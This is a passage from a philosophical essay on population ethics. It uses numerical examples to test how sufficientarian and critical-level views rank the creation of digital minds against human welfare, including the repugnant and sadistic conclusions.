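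The count is just as permissive about bad lives. Zameska notes that adding people below the threshold leaves it unchanged, so creating a billion minds in torment would be neutral. *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2021) adds that using the count can lead to very unequal distributions when there isn't enough welfare for everyone to reach the threshold. If two minds have 10 units of welfare to share, giving all 10 to one of them is better by this measure.

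Crisp's absolute priority corrects this by giving more weight to people further below the threshold. As Segall explains in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, Crisp finds the threshold by asking whether a person's request for help would arouse an impartial spectator's compassion. It is unclear how to apply this test to a mind that doesn't exist yet, since it can't ask for anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formula for this kind of view gives each outcome two scores. The main score ignores any welfare above the threshold and applies a priority function to the rest. The second score adds up welfare above the threshold and is used only to break ties in the main score. The formula is for fixed populations, so anyone who extends it to new minds has to choose a zero point for the main score.

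If the main score starts at the neutral level, a new mind at 1 adds 0.095 to it. No gain above the threshold can outweigh that, so creating this one mind would be better than raising 10 billion people from 50 to 100. It would take 67 billion such minds to outrank 10 billion people at 100, fewer than total prioritarianism requires. Zameska argues that a similar view, described by the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, leads to the repugnant conclusion just as prioritarianism does.

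Most sufficientarians would measure from the threshold instead. Bossert and colleagues observe that existing sufficientarian theories also use the threshold as the critical level, at least implicitly. The table does the same for absolute priority, which it compares with Frankfurt's count and Huseby's view.

| Mind added | Number who have enough | Absolute priority | Shortfalls only |
|---|---|---|---|
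| At −10 | No difference | Worse | Worse |
| At 9 | No difference | Worse | Slightly worse |
| At 11 | Better | Better, but only as a tie-breaker | No difference |
| At 50 | Better, by the same amount | Better, by more, but only as a tie-breaker | No difference |

### A world with nobody in it

Huseby holds that insufficiency is worse the more people suffer from it and the further they fall short. One way to make this precise is to give each life below the threshold a weighted shortfall of

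g(θ) − g(w)

and each life at or above the threshold a shortfall of 0. The best outcome is the one with the smallest total. With θ at 10 and the example function, each mind below the threshold gets the same penalty as it does with a critical level of 10, such as 0.039 for a mind at 9. The difference is that a mind at 50 now adds nothing on the other side.

On this view, creating a billion minds at welfare level 50 and one at 9 is worse than creating nobody, because only the small shortfall of the mind at 9 counts.

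In practice, this view counts against creating minds in large numbers for their own sake in almost any case. An operator who runs a billion minds can hardly guarantee that every one will reach 10. If one in a million ended up at 9, there would be about a thousand shortfalls, and no amount of happiness among the rest could compensate for them. The same reasoning applies to human children, some of whom will also fall short. Someone who uses this view to protect humans from digital competitors has to accept that it gives no welfare-based reason for humanity to continue.

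If only shortfalls count, no world can be better than an empty one, because an empty world has none. A world of ten billion people at welfare level 100 is only as good as an empty world, and it becomes worse if one person falls below the threshold, to 9. According to Zameska, the philosopher Paula Casal called a milder version of this the "empty world" objection. Zameska readily accepts that an empty world is better than one full of people just below the threshold, but Zameska's theory, unlike Huseby's, ranks a world of flourishing people above an empty one.

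Under this view, deleting a mind also makes the world no worse once the mind has accumulated 10 units of welfare. On the server that produces one unit a year for 80 years, replacing the mind every year still makes the world worse. But replacing it every ten years creates eight lives at 10, which is as good as running one mind throughout or leaving the server off. An objection to such a deletion would have to rest on something else, such as the mind's rights.

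This view supports the second claim made by those who favor leaving resources with humans, since it implies that adding low-welfare minds makes the world worse. Unlike critical-level prioritarianism, it also implies that even flourishing minds have no claim on the budget before they exist. But on this view, raising humans from 50 to 56 doesn't make the world better either, so it supports giving resources to humans only when they are below the threshold.

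### Huseby's replies

Kyllönen, in *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics*, describes two objections that Huseby considered to a theory that counts only shortfalls. The Indifference Objection is that the theory ranks a population of billions whose lives are "filled to the brink with pure joy" as equally good as a handful of people who barely have enough. The Lexicality Objection is that the theory ranks the handful as better if the billions include even one slightly insufficient life.

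The handful in Kyllönen's example is two lizards basking in the sun. They have enough because he favours a separate threshold for each species. Separate thresholds would be risky for digital minds, because a manufacturer could design minds whose welfare can't exceed 1 and then declare that they have enough. On a common scale with the threshold θ at 10, the fair comparison is with two minds at 10 instead of the lizards, and the objection is about as strong.

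Huseby replied that these results should be weighed against the implications of letting good lives make up for bad ones, such as what Arrhenius called the very repugnant conclusion. This is the conclusion that, for any population of excellent lives, a population with many miserable lives is better if it also has enough lives barely worth living. One example compares 10 billion people at welfare 100 with a population of a billion minds at −50 and a much larger number at 1. Total utilitarians prefer the second population once it has more than 1,050 billion minds at 1. Total prioritarians using the example function also prefer it, but only above about 1,650 billion. On Huseby's view, no number of minds at 1 would make the second population better.

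This is a strong reason for refusing to let good lives offset bad ones, but a weak reason for ignoring good lives when there are no bad ones to offset. Someone who gave shortfalls absolute priority and used welfare above the threshold only to break ties could reject the very repugnant conclusion and still prefer the joyful billions to the two minds at 10. By ignoring welfare above the threshold, Huseby ensures that no number of minds just above it can outrank a population with excellent lives. If welfare above 10 broke ties, just over 900 billion minds at 11 would outrank the 10 billion people at 100.

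The threshold also has to be high enough for the view to avoid the original repugnant conclusion. Bailey, in *Do Future People Matter?*, quotes Huseby as setting it where people have "a reasonable chance of being content." That seems well above neutral for a human life of normal length. But a digital copy that runs for only a week could be perfectly content throughout and still have a lifetime welfare near zero.

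A threshold above neutral brings back the sadistic conclusion, because 61 minds at 9 have a larger total shortfall than one mind at −10. To avoid this, Huseby added a second threshold at the neutral level. He proposed that lives below neutral are "lexically worse" than lives that are good but insufficient, so one mind at −10 is worse than any number of minds at 9. Bossert and colleagues later found a different way to avoid both the repugnant and sadistic conclusions, which requires separating the critical level from the sufficiency threshold.

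Kyllönen defends the view partly on practical grounds. He argues that if there are billions of joyful people and one who lacks enough, we should take the theory as a reason to help that person, rather than to favor the world with two lizards. He also allows other values to count in the overall assessment. This makes the view easier to accept, but a value such as knowledge or achievement could also give people a reason to create flourishing digital minds, and the view would then protect human budgets less.

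### Reducing the number who fall short

Zameska proposes "revised lexical sufficientarianism", which also counts welfare above the threshold. On this view, the better of two outcomes is the one with fewer people below the threshold. If the numbers are equal, the better outcome is the one with the smaller total shortfall, and if the shortfalls are equal too, it is the one with more welfare above the threshold.

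This fixes many of the problems with Frankfurt's count. Adding minds below the threshold now always makes the world worse. How far people fall below the threshold also matters, at least between groups of the same size, so two people at −10 are better than one at −100 and one at −1,000. A world of people at 1,000 is better than an equally large world of people at 11.

Zameska argues that the theory does better in population ethics than prioritarianism or Tännsjö's version of sufficientarianism, because it blocks the usual argument for the repugnant conclusion. That argument starts by adding lives that are worth living and harm nobody. If the added minds have welfare of 1, they fall below the threshold, so adding them makes things worse and the argument fails at its first step. With minds at 11, the argument can still lead to the milder conclusion that enough lives just above the threshold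 are better than a smaller number of excellent ones.

The greater difficulty is that the theory ranks creating one mind at −1,000 above creating two minds at 9, because it first minimises the number of minds below the threshold. Critical-level prioritarianism implies a sadistic result like this only when the slightly good lives are numerous, and Huseby's second threshold rules it out. Zameska criticises Frankfurt's count for ranking one person at 11 and a long series of people in torment above three people at 9. The revised theory reverses that ranking when there are more than three people in torment, but not when there are only one or two.

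The philosopher Richard Arneson raised a related objection using people who already exist. In his case, we can either raise millions of people from conditions like those of a concentration camp almost to the threshold, or give one person just below it a tiny benefit that takes her across. Zameska's theory favours the tiny benefit. Zameska concedes that this is troubling but argues that the same absolute priority for crossing the threshold lets the theory avoid problems at least as serious elsewhere. That defence depends on how well the theory performs when populations vary, and the case of the mind at −1,000 suggests that it performs poorly.

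Huseby's view gives the better answer in Arneson's case. Raising a million minds from −50 to 9 would reduce the total weighted shortfall by about 148 million, while raising one mind from 9 to 10 would reduce it by 0.039.

### Workers below the threshold

A sufficientarian who would never create a mind at 9 for its own sake may still create one because of what it does for others. Suppose that digital workers with a lifetime welfare of 9 could produce enough food and medicine to raise humans from 0 to 10. Each human lifted removes a weighted shortfall of 0.632, and each worker adds 0.0387. Since

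0.632 / 0.0387 ≈ 16.3

creating up to 16 workers for each human lifted makes the world better. If a billion humans were at 0, the view could recommend creating 16 billion minds that each lack enough.

The number depends on how the theory counts shortfalls. This table shows the largest number of workers per human that still improves the outcome.

| Theory | Workers at 9 | Workers at 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
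| Maximise the number who have enough | No limit | No limit |
| Minimise weighted shortfalls | 16 | 1 |
| Minimise unweighted shortfalls | 9 | 1 |
| Minimise the number who fall short, then their shortfalls | 1 | 1 |

Huseby's second threshold, which stops a miserable mind from being the better addition, changes these figures when the humans start below neutral. Suppose the workers raise one human from −1 to 1. Without the second threshold, that benefit would justify creating at most five workers at 9. With it, raising a life from below neutral takes absolute priority over shortfalls above neutral, so the same benefit would justify creating any number of workers, even at 1.

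An operator would usually have better options. Machines without welfare might do the same work without adding any shortfalls, or the operator could improve the workers' lives until they reached the threshold. Once the workers exist, these theories also give their shortfalls weight against human luxuries. If θ is 10, Huseby's view would count raising one worker from 9 to 10 as an improvement even if humans at 50 each lost up to 40 units. So people who hope that sufficientarianism will preserve human wealth have a strong interest in preventing the creation of such workers.

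### Small differences near the threshold

Under theories with a threshold, tiny differences in welfare can matter greatly. Cato and Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, compare sufficientarianism with prospect utilitarianism, a theory that Chung proposed in 2017. Prospect utilitarians add up a value for each person, which is 0 when the person has just enough resources, falls steeply below that point and rises more gently above it. Chung designed the theory to favour getting as many people as possible to the threshold while avoiding sudden jumps in its rankings.

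Continuity, the absence of jumps, requires that if one outcome is better than another, it remains better when everyone's welfare changes by a small enough amount. Cato and Chung think this matters because nobody can measure welfare precisely. Without continuity, a minor measurement error could reverse a ranking. This is a serious concern for digital minds, whose welfare may be much harder to measure than a human's.

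Absolute priority fails this requirement if welfare above the threshold breaks ties. With a threshold of 10, raising a billion minds from 50 to 60 while one other mind drops from 10.01 to 10 is an improvement, since everyone still has enough. If the other mind drops to 9.99 instead, the change makes things worse, despite the billion gains. Zameska's theory has the same implications in both cases.

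The objection has less force against Huseby's view without its second threshold, because the harm then grows smoothly with the size of the error. A mind that slips from 10 to 9.99 adds only 0.00037 to the total shortfall. Small errors can still matter when many minds share them. If a billion copies of one design were at 9.99 instead of 10, their combined shortfall would equal that of about 580,000 humans falling from 10 to 0. Adding the second threshold creates a jump at the neutral level, where a drop from 0.01 to −0.01 would outweigh any number of minds falling from 10 to 1.

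Cato and Chung also respond to two defenders of sufficientarianism. Ben Davies argues that outcomes with almost identical welfare might differ a lot in something else that matters, such as autonomy, which could justify a jump. Lasse Nielsen objects that critics rely on "empty numbers" that may not reflect how the underlying value works, since some values can be fully satisfied. Cato and Chung reply that such defences need precise definitions, and they show that continuity across everything ethically relevant is a separate question from whether only welfare is relevant. Davies's defence is therefore coherent, but someone who compares outcomes by lifetime welfare alone can't use it. Nielsen's defence doesn't help here either, because a mind at 50 is by definition better off than a mind at 10.

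Chung's other complaint concerns lifeboat cases, in which some people must fall short however we divide the resources. Suppose ten running minds have 50 units of welfare to share, and each needs 10 to have enough. Minimising weighted shortfalls gives each mind 5, so nobody has enough. Maximising the number who have enough gives five minds 10 each and the others nothing. Davies replies that sufficientarians can handle these cases correctly by considering the size of each benefit. In a real lifeboat, sharing the water equally might kill everyone, and the resulting welfare levels would already reflect that. If equal sharing leaves all ten minds at 5, it is far from obvious that five of them should get nothing.

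### What could make the threshold matter

Segall objects that no underlying value explains why a threshold should affect which outcomes are better. He starts by asking who benefits from the special importance of having enough. It cannot only be the person who helps, by acting virtuously, as Crisp's appeal to compassion might suggest, because sufficientarians also welcome it when someone rises above the threshold by striking gold and nobody has shown any compassion.

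Sufficientarians can't explain their priority for people below the threshold simply by the benefit to the recipient. Suppose a spoonful of caviar would give a hungry homeless person and a wealthy enthusiast exactly the same amount of welfare. Sufficientarians would still prefer to give it to the homeless person. The good of the group can't explain the priority either. With a threshold of 20, sufficientarians prefer two people at welfare levels 21 and 22 to two at 19 and 25, even though the second pair has more welfare in total.

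Segall then considers a patient, Agnes, who is equally likely to be at 0 or at 11. One treatment adds 10 units only if she is at 0, and another only if she is at 11, so both offer her the same expected gain. Sufficientarians who give extra weight to crossing the threshold must prefer the second, which could take her over the threshold to 21, and this preference isn't based on what is better for her. Segall concludes that the threshold must rest on an impersonal value, one that doesn't depend on being good for anyone. He considers candidates such as equality, desert and beauty, but finds none that fits.

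His argument seems especially damaging in the case of new minds. A mind at 9 has a life that is good for it, and its creation may harm nobody, yet Huseby counts its existence as bad and can't explain this by pointing to what the mind has lost. Prioritarians also rely on an impersonal value, as Segall acknowledges, but total prioritarians at least agree that a life that is good for its subject makes the world better.

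Sufficientarians can escape the argument by treating sufficiency as a duty to people who exist, because Segall criticizes only claims about which outcomes are better. But such a duty, like a prioritarian rule of conduct, doesn't support the claim that creating minds at a welfare level of 9 makes the world worse.

*Sufficiency Grounded as Sufficiently Free*, a reply to Segall, proposes autonomy as the missing value. Autonomy is good for the person who has it, and the paper argues that it also has impersonal value. This is a promising basis for a threshold, since it is natural to think that someone can be free enough to run their own life. But it would be a threshold of autonomy, which may have little to do with a mind's welfare. A digital servant designed to love its work could have a lifetime welfare of 100 and still not be free enough, while a short-lived mind with a lifetime welfare of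 9 might have as much freedom as it could use.

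## Sufficientarianism with a separate critical level

Sufficientarians who use the threshold as their critical level can't avoid both the repugnant conclusion and the sadistic conclusion unless they add something like Huseby's second threshold. Bossert and colleagues see no reason in advance why the threshold θ and the critical level should be equal. They show that a sufficientarian can avoid both conclusions by setting θ exactly at neutral and the critical level above it. But a single mind slightly below neutral then outweighs any number of excellent lives.

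### A shortfall total and a tie-breaker

The ranking builds on Crisp's absolute priority. Everyone below θ contributes to a shortfall total, and everyone at or above θ contributes to a tie-breaking total, where l is the critical level:

shortfall total = sum of g(θ) − g(w) over lives below θ

tie-breaking total = sum of g(w) − g(l) over lives at or above θ

The population with the smaller shortfall total is better. If the shortfall totals are equal, the population with the larger tie-breaking total is better.

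Suppose that θ is 0, l is 10 and ten humans are at welfare 50. Under the example function, their tie-breaking total is 3.61. A new mind at 5 has enough but is below the critical level, so it lowers the total to 3.37. Adding another mind at 50 would more than make up for this. A new mind at −1 creates a shortfall of 0.105, which nothing above the threshold can make up for.

Bossert and colleagues also allow a fixed penalty for each life below θ, on top of its shortfall. A larger penalty gives more weight to the number of lives below θ relative to the size of their shortfalls. Suppose θ is 10 and one unit is transferred from a mind at 10 to a mind at −10. The total shortfall drops from 2.350 to 2.130, but another mind is now below the threshold, so the transfer counts as a worsening if the penalty exceeds 0.22. Sufficientarians who want every such transfer to count as an improvement must set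 the penalty to zero, as the examples here do.

When the population is fixed and there is enough for everyone to reach θ, these rankings recommend maximising the sum of g(w) while keeping everyone at or above θ. There is some evidence that people like such rules. In experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, cited by Bossert and colleagues, utilitarianism with a guaranteed minimum received more support than either plain utilitarianism or complete priority for the worst off. But this is evidence about sharing among existing people, and a guaranteed minimum that appeals to people may be well above the neutral level.

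### Why the critical level can't be below the threshold

A sufficientarian might want a high threshold, so that existing minds get generous support, and a low critical level, so that creating minds with modestly good lives counts as good. Bossert and colleagues prove that this combination violates the Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

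For example, let θ be 10 and the critical level 5:

1. A mind at 8 is above the critical level, so minds at 2 and 8 are better than a mind at 2 alone.
2. Now compare minds at 2 and 8 with minds at 2 and 11. In the first pair, both are below the threshold. In the second, only the mind at 2 is.
3. Absolute priority lets the groups below the threshold decide. Since 2 and 8 together are better than 2 alone, the first pair is better.
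4. But the second pair gives one mind 11 instead of 8 and leaves the other unchanged, so by the Pareto principle it is better.

The contradiction disappears if the critical level is at or above the threshold, because adding a mind at 8 then makes things worse. It also disappears under a different form of absolute priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formula, with welfare measured from neutral, has a critical level of 0 even when the threshold θ is 10. It satisfies the Pareto principle because its main score also counts the welfare of lives above the threshold, up to θ. But this formula leads to the repugnant conclusion, so it doesn't help someone who wants to discourage the creation of low-welfare minds.

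### The combination that avoids both conclusions

The authors' Theorem 4 identifies which members of this family lead to each conclusion.

| Threshold θ | Critical level | Repugnant conclusion? | Sadistic conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above neutral | At or above θ | No | Yes |
| Neutral | Neutral | Yes | No |
| Neutral | Above neutral | No | No |
| Below neutral | Below neutral | Yes | Yes |
| Below neutral | Neutral | Yes | No |
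| Below neutral | Above neutral | No | Yes |

This view avoids the repugnant conclusion if and only if θ or the critical level is above neutral. If θ is above neutral, a population at θ has no shortfall, while a population of any size between neutral and θ has some, so the population at θ is better. If θ is at or below neutral but the critical level is above it, lives just above neutral lower the tie-breaking total and excellent lives raise it, so no number of barely good lives can outrank the excellent ones. If neither is above neutral, every barely good life adds a positive amount to the tie-breaking total, so enough of them outrank any excellent population.

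The sadistic conclusion follows if θ is above neutral, because enough good lives below θ have a larger total shortfall than one slightly bad life. If θ is exactly neutral, the conclusion can't follow, because all bad lives and no good lives create a shortfall, and the shortfall total always takes precedence. If θ is below neutral, slightly bad lives and good lives both enter the tie-breaking total, so the sadistic conclusion follows unless the critical level is exactly neutral.

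The next table compares a θ of 10 with a θ of 0, keeping the critical level at 10. Each number is the amount the new mind adds to the shortfall or tie-breaking total.

| Welfare of the added mind | θ = 10, critical level 10 | θ = 0, critical level 10 |
|---:|---|---|
| −1 | Worse: shortfall of 0.737 | Worse: shortfall of 0.105 |
| 5 | Worse: shortfall of 0.239 | Worse, as a tie-breaker: −0.239 |
| 9 | Worse: shortfall of 0.039 | Worse, as a tie-breaker: −0.039 |
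| 11 | Better, as a tie-breaker: +0.035 | Better, as a tie-breaker: +0.035 |
| 50 | Better, as a tie-breaker: +0.361 | Better, as a tie-breaker: +0.361 |

On both versions, adding a mind at welfare level 5 or 9 is bad, so both support the claim that adding low-welfare minds doesn't make the world better. They differ in whether adding better-off minds can compensate. If θ is 10, one mind at 9 outweighs any number of minds at 50, but if θ is 0, one mind at 50 makes up for nine minds at 9.

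If no life is below neutral, the version with θ set to 0 ranks populations exactly as critical-level prioritarianism does. It therefore shares that view's milder repugnant conclusion, in which 106 billion minds at 11 outrank 10 billion people at 100.

It also comes close to the sadistic conclusion. Adding one mind at exactly 0 lowers the tie-breaking total by 0.632, and adding 17 minds at 9 lowers it by 0.658. So creating one mind with a neutral life is better than creating 17 minds with good lives. If the one mind is at −0.01 instead, adding it is worse than adding any number of minds at 9. The theorem is correct, but someone troubled by the sadistic conclusion will probably find this result troubling too.

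### Large programmes and rare failures

Suppose an operator creates many minds, most of which reach a welfare level of 50, while the rest fail and end up below neutral. The table shows the highest failure rate at which the programme would not make the world worse.

| View | Failures at −1 | Failures at −50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total utilitarianism | 98% | 50% |
| Total prioritarianism | 90% | 0.67% |
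| Prioritarianism with a critical level of 10 | 33% | 0.24% |
| Sufficientarianism with θ = 0 and a critical level of 10 | 0% | 0% |

If θ is 0, a trillion minds at 50 and one at −0.01 are worse than no minds. A large enough programme will probably produce a mind below neutral even if the failure rate is low. If each mind has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of falling below neutral, a programme of a billion minds has a 63% chance of at least one failure, and a programme of ten billion is almost certain to have one.

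In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, Sakamoto (2022) constructs a similar ranking that puts bad lives first, and objects that it is fragile. Removing the jump at neutral welfare doesn't necessarily fix this. Another of his rankings, which has no such jump when the population size is fixed, adds a total with an upper limit to a kind of geometric mean that is zero if anyone's welfare is zero or less. This ranking also avoids both conclusions, but adding one neutral life to a "galactic utopia" of trillions would reduce the mean to zero. Since the total can't exceed its limit, making everyone else happier might never compensate.

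The failure-rate problem applies equally to having children, since any generation is large enough to include some babies who live only briefly and in pain. Holtug's last inhabitants of Earth would have to let humanity die out if even one new person in 100,000 would be miserable. This case was meant as a problem for people who think happy lives add no value. The same result follows here, where happy lives add value only as a tie-breaker, unless continuing the species would prevent more suffering than it caused.

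Digital minds might do better than human children by this standard. If an operator noticed that a mind was at −1, they could keep it running in pleasant conditions until the good outweighed the bad. This would take a little over a year if a good year is worth one unit, and it can't be done for a baby who has died. The operator would need to measure welfare very accurately near the neutral level, which may be impossible. Still, someone who adopts this view to protect humans from digital competitors could end up with a stronger objection to human procreation than to careful digital creation.

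Uncertainty makes the view stricter still. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) compares risky options by the expected size of the shortfalls that might actually occur, and uses gains above the threshold only to break ties. Any chance of a shortfall, however small, takes precedence over those gains. The paper assumes a fixed population, but if we extend its rule to new minds, a one-in-a-billion chance of creating one mind at −1 makes a programme worse than creating no minds, even if it would otherwise create a trillion minds at 50.

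An operator could avoid this by measuring shortfall using each mind's expected welfare. A mind with a 99.9% chance of 50 and a 0.1% chance of −50 has an expected welfare of 49.9, so by this measure it has no shortfall. But if the operator runs a million such minds with independent risks, about a thousand of them will be miserable, and the calculation gives their misery no priority.

Adler and colleagues also prove that absolute priority and the Pareto principle together conflict with the standard approach to risk, which assigns each outcome a number and averages these numbers, weighted by probability. No assignment of single numbers to outcomes can represent a ranking in which the smallest shortfall outweighs every gain above the threshold. A view that ignores welfare above the threshold, like Huseby's original one, is compatible with the standard approach, but it implies that making people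 better off is not an improvement when everyone already has enough.

A θ of 0 may not be a sufficiency threshold in any ordinary sense. Adler and colleagues think of the threshold as equivalent to a poverty line, and Bossert and colleagues associate it with fundamental human needs. It is odd to say that someone whose life is merely neutral has enough. With θ at 0, the view is critical-level prioritarianism with absolute priority for bad lives, and Francis notes that few people find such priority plausible. The view implies, for example, that it would be an improvement to lower ten billion humans from 100 to 0 to raise one existing mind from −0.01 to 0.

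### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

A more modest claim is that some suffering is so terrible that no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for it. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, presents an argument for this without endorsing the conclusion. It uses two main premises:

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
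- However many good lives we add to a population, adding enough lives that are only just not worth living alongside them makes the outcome worse overall.

Mogensen also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that unaffected people don't change it. He first shows from these assumptions that even one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad ones. If one tortured life were at least as good as, for example, 1,000 barely bad lives, then ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as ten trillion barely bad ones. The same holds for any number of tortured lives, which contradicts the first premise.

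By the second premise, for any group of new, happy minds, some number of barely bad lives would outweigh the good of creating them. One tortured life is worse than that number of barely bad lives. So creating the happy minds along with one tortured mind makes the world worse, however many happy minds there are.

This is weaker than setting θ at 0, because it gives such weight only to extreme suffering. It also can't directly support a θ of 0, because shortfalls below neutral would then add up, and enough lives at −0.01 would be worse than ten billion lives at −100. That contradicts Mogensen's first premise.

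His premises fit better with a much lower threshold. If θ were −50, a mind at −60 would outweigh any amount of happiness, while a mind at −1 would count only in the tie-breaking total. That would make the failure-rate problem much less severe. But by Theorem 4, lowering θ below neutral brings back either the repugnant conclusion or the sadistic conclusion. With a critical level of 10, for instance, adding one mind at −10 would again be better than adding 61 minds at 9. So no sufficientarian view in this family can avoid both conclusions and also let excellent lives make up for a slightly bad one.

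In Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a blissful city's happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Mogensen thinks our reaction has more to do with the wrongness of using the child than with the modest claim, which the story might seem to support. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that the child is in a distant country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering but would certainly be lost if anyone rescued her. This matters for digital minds because a miserable mind might be an accidental failure rather than a means to anyone's happiness.

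He thinks the most serious problem with the modest claim is that it seems to make extinction desirable, because the future will probably contain some tortured lives. He suggests two replies: we could set the level so low that perhaps nobody will ever fall to it, or we could say that people have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on which outcome is better. If θ is 0, only the second reply is available, since lives slightly below neutral are surely not that rare.

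Giving up the assumption that all populations are comparable doesn't help much. The argument then shows only that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any amount of happiness. But Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people. For fewer than ten billion of them to have tortured lives, each person's chance of such a life would have to be below about one in a billion billion.

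He also considers rejecting the second premise, so that some lives are good enough to justify any number of barely bad ones. One way is to give each life two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for more trivial goods, and to give the first score priority. A programme that produced many failures with slightly bad lives could then be worthwhile if it also created a few minds with deeply good lives. This requires giving up the assumption, shared by every view compared here, that a single number can measure lifetime welfare.

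### How little it takes to avoid the repugnant conclusion

In Bossert and colleagues' theorem, a view avoids the repugnant conclusion if, for at least one excellent population and one positive welfare level, no larger population at that level is better. Even a view with a very small critical level meets this condition. With θ at 0 and a critical level of 0.01, no number of minds at 0.005 would be better than 10 billion people at 100. But 107 billion minds at 1 would be better, compared with 106 billion under total prioritarianism, and anyone who objected to Parfit's original example would object to this one.

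The authors acknowledge that the condition is weak but note that their rankings satisfy stronger ones. For instance, any number of people at a certain welfare level, even one, is at least as good as any larger population below that level. With θ at 0 and a critical level of 10, one mind at 10 ranks above a trillion at 9.99. Sakamoto proves a similar result, which he calls a reversed repugnant conclusion, for a wide range of views, but he regards it as a serious defect when the critical level is high.

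He also considers more demanding conditions. His weak repugnant conclusion is that, at some positive welfare level, a large enough population outranks any population of good lives, however excellent. His weak sadistic conclusion is that adding a worse group to an existing population can be better than adding a better group. Ruling out the weak sadistic conclusion in its strongest form means accepting separability.

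Sakamoto proves that no complete and transitive ranking can avoid both of these if it also meets three mild requirements. Equalising welfare without changing the total must never make things worse, raising everyone in an equal population must make things better, and there must be at least one population to which we can add some life without making it better or worse. The proof resembles the argument from mere addition. Suppose that the neutral addition is a life at 10:

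1. By separability, adding lives at 10 makes no difference to any population. So ten people at 100 are as good as the same ten people with 990 minds at 10.
2. Sharing the 10,900 units equally puts everyone at 10.9, which is at least as good.
3. Raising everyone to 11 is better.

A thousand lives at welfare level 11 are therefore better than ten at 100, and a similar argument applies to any starting population. The sufficientarian view with θ at 0 satisfies the three requirements and separability, so it cannot avoid its milder repugnant conclusion.

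Sakamoto slightly weakens the ban on the weak sadistic conclusion and finds that a ranking based on the worst off can then avoid both conclusions. To compare populations of different sizes, the ranking adds imaginary people to the smaller one until the sizes match, each at the welfare level of its best-off member. Any new mind worse off than the best-off existing person then makes the world worse, so adding a mind at 99 to a world of humans at 100 is bad. This would strongly discourage creating low-welfare minds, but also nearly all other minds and most children. If we also require that small changes in welfare not cause jumps in the ranking, and that a gain for one person at nobody's expense count as an improvement, this way of avoiding both conclusions is ruled out too.

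Dropping the requirement that some addition is neutral allows a ranking that Sakamoto calls "repugnant in the truest sense of the word." It always ranks the smaller population higher, so one mind in torment ranks above two in bliss.

Another possibility is to give up the assumption that all populations are comparable. *Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2025) takes this approach. In that paper, a threshold is the margin by which one population's value must exceed that of a population of a different size to count as better, not a level at which someone has enough. For example, a critical-level utilitarian with a critical level of 10 could require a margin of 10 units for each extra person. One mind at −10 is 20 units below the critical level, and five minds at 1 are 45 units below it in total. The difference of 25 is less than the 40 required when the populations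 differ by four people, so neither addition is better. This view avoids both the repugnant and sadistic conclusions, as the paper defines them, without giving bad lives absolute priority. But it is equivalent to using every critical level from 0 to 20 at once, so it also has the greedy neutrality that Thornley and Broome describe, in which adding enough mediocre minds can stop a clear loss to humans from counting as a change for the worse.

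## Repugnant conclusions that remain when a population already exists

Many of the comparisons so far have been between two complete populations, such as 106 billion digital minds and 10 billion people. Nobody will face quite that choice, because digital minds would join a world that already contains humans and animals, and where billions of people have already lived and died. On some views, these existing and past lives affect which new lives it is best to add. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that once we take them into account, almost every view implies a repugnant conclusion, including several that philosophers hoped would avoid one.

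The argument is a serious problem for views that rank populations by average welfare. It is less of a problem for critical-level and sufficientarian views, which avoid the main result but have other implications that may be as bad.

### Choosing what to add to a background population

Suppose we can add either some excellent lives or a larger number of barely good ones to a background population that the choice doesn't affect. Spears and Budolfson say that a view implies the repugnant conclusion if, for any number of excellent lives and any welfare level just above neutral, there is some background to which adding enough lives at that level would be better than adding the excellent ones. The background can be empty, so this includes Parfit's original case. They extend the very repugnant conclusion in the same way, with any number of miserable lives added alongside the barely good ones.

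They prove that a view implies even the very repugnant version if it meets three conditions:

- **Ordering.** The view can compare any two populations, its ranking is transitive, and it doesn't matter which individual has which level of welfare.
- **Aggregation.** Take any group and add enough lives at a single level. The result is worse than a population of the same size with everyone slightly above that level, and better than one with everyone slightly below it. A tiny share of a population therefore can't decide its value.
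- **A sign condition.** If everyone in each population has the same welfare, then either a larger population at a higher positive level is better than a smaller one at a lower positive level, or any population of good lives is better than any population of bad ones. A view needs to satisfy only one of these.

Average utilitarianism meets all three. The proof goes as follows when the excellent lives are 10 billion people at welfare 100:

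1. Start with a background of 10 trillion minds at 0.5. Adding the 10 billion people raises the average only to 0.599, so the result is worse than the same number of individuals all at 0.6.
2. Add 10 billion minds at −50 and 50 trillion minds at 1 instead. The average is now 0.908, so the result is better than the same number of individuals all at 0.9.
3. A population with everyone at 0.9 is better than a smaller one with everyone at 0.6.
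4. By transitivity, adding the miserable and barely good minds is better than adding the 10 billion people.

Without the miserable minds, average utilitarians would need about 2.5 trillion minds at welfare 1 to prefer them to the people, while average prioritarians using the example function would need only about 209 billion. Average prioritarianism avoids the repugnant conclusion only when the background population is empty or well enough off.

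Average views can even do worse than total utilitarianism here. In one of Spears and Budolfson's examples, ten lives at −10 already exist, and the choice is between adding ten lives at 9 and adding 10,000 lives at one millionth. The first option brings the average to −0.5 and the second to about −0.01, so average utilitarians choose the barely good lives, while total utilitarians choose the ten good ones.

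An average utilitarian could object that the background in these examples is contrived. With a background of 10 billion humans at 50, adding the people at 100 would be better than adding any number of minds at 1. The swap is an improvement only if the average, with the excellent lives included, is below 1. Spears and Budolfson reply that every real choice has some background, since nobody can change the past, and that the background doesn't affect whether the swap is repugnant. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the real average is low enough for the swap to count as an improvement. It might be if insects and other tiny animals have welfare, because they are so numerous that the average over all lives could already be close to neutral.

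### Which prioritarian and sufficientarian views escape

All four views in the table are separable, so what they imply about creating the new minds does not depend on how many others, if any, already exist.

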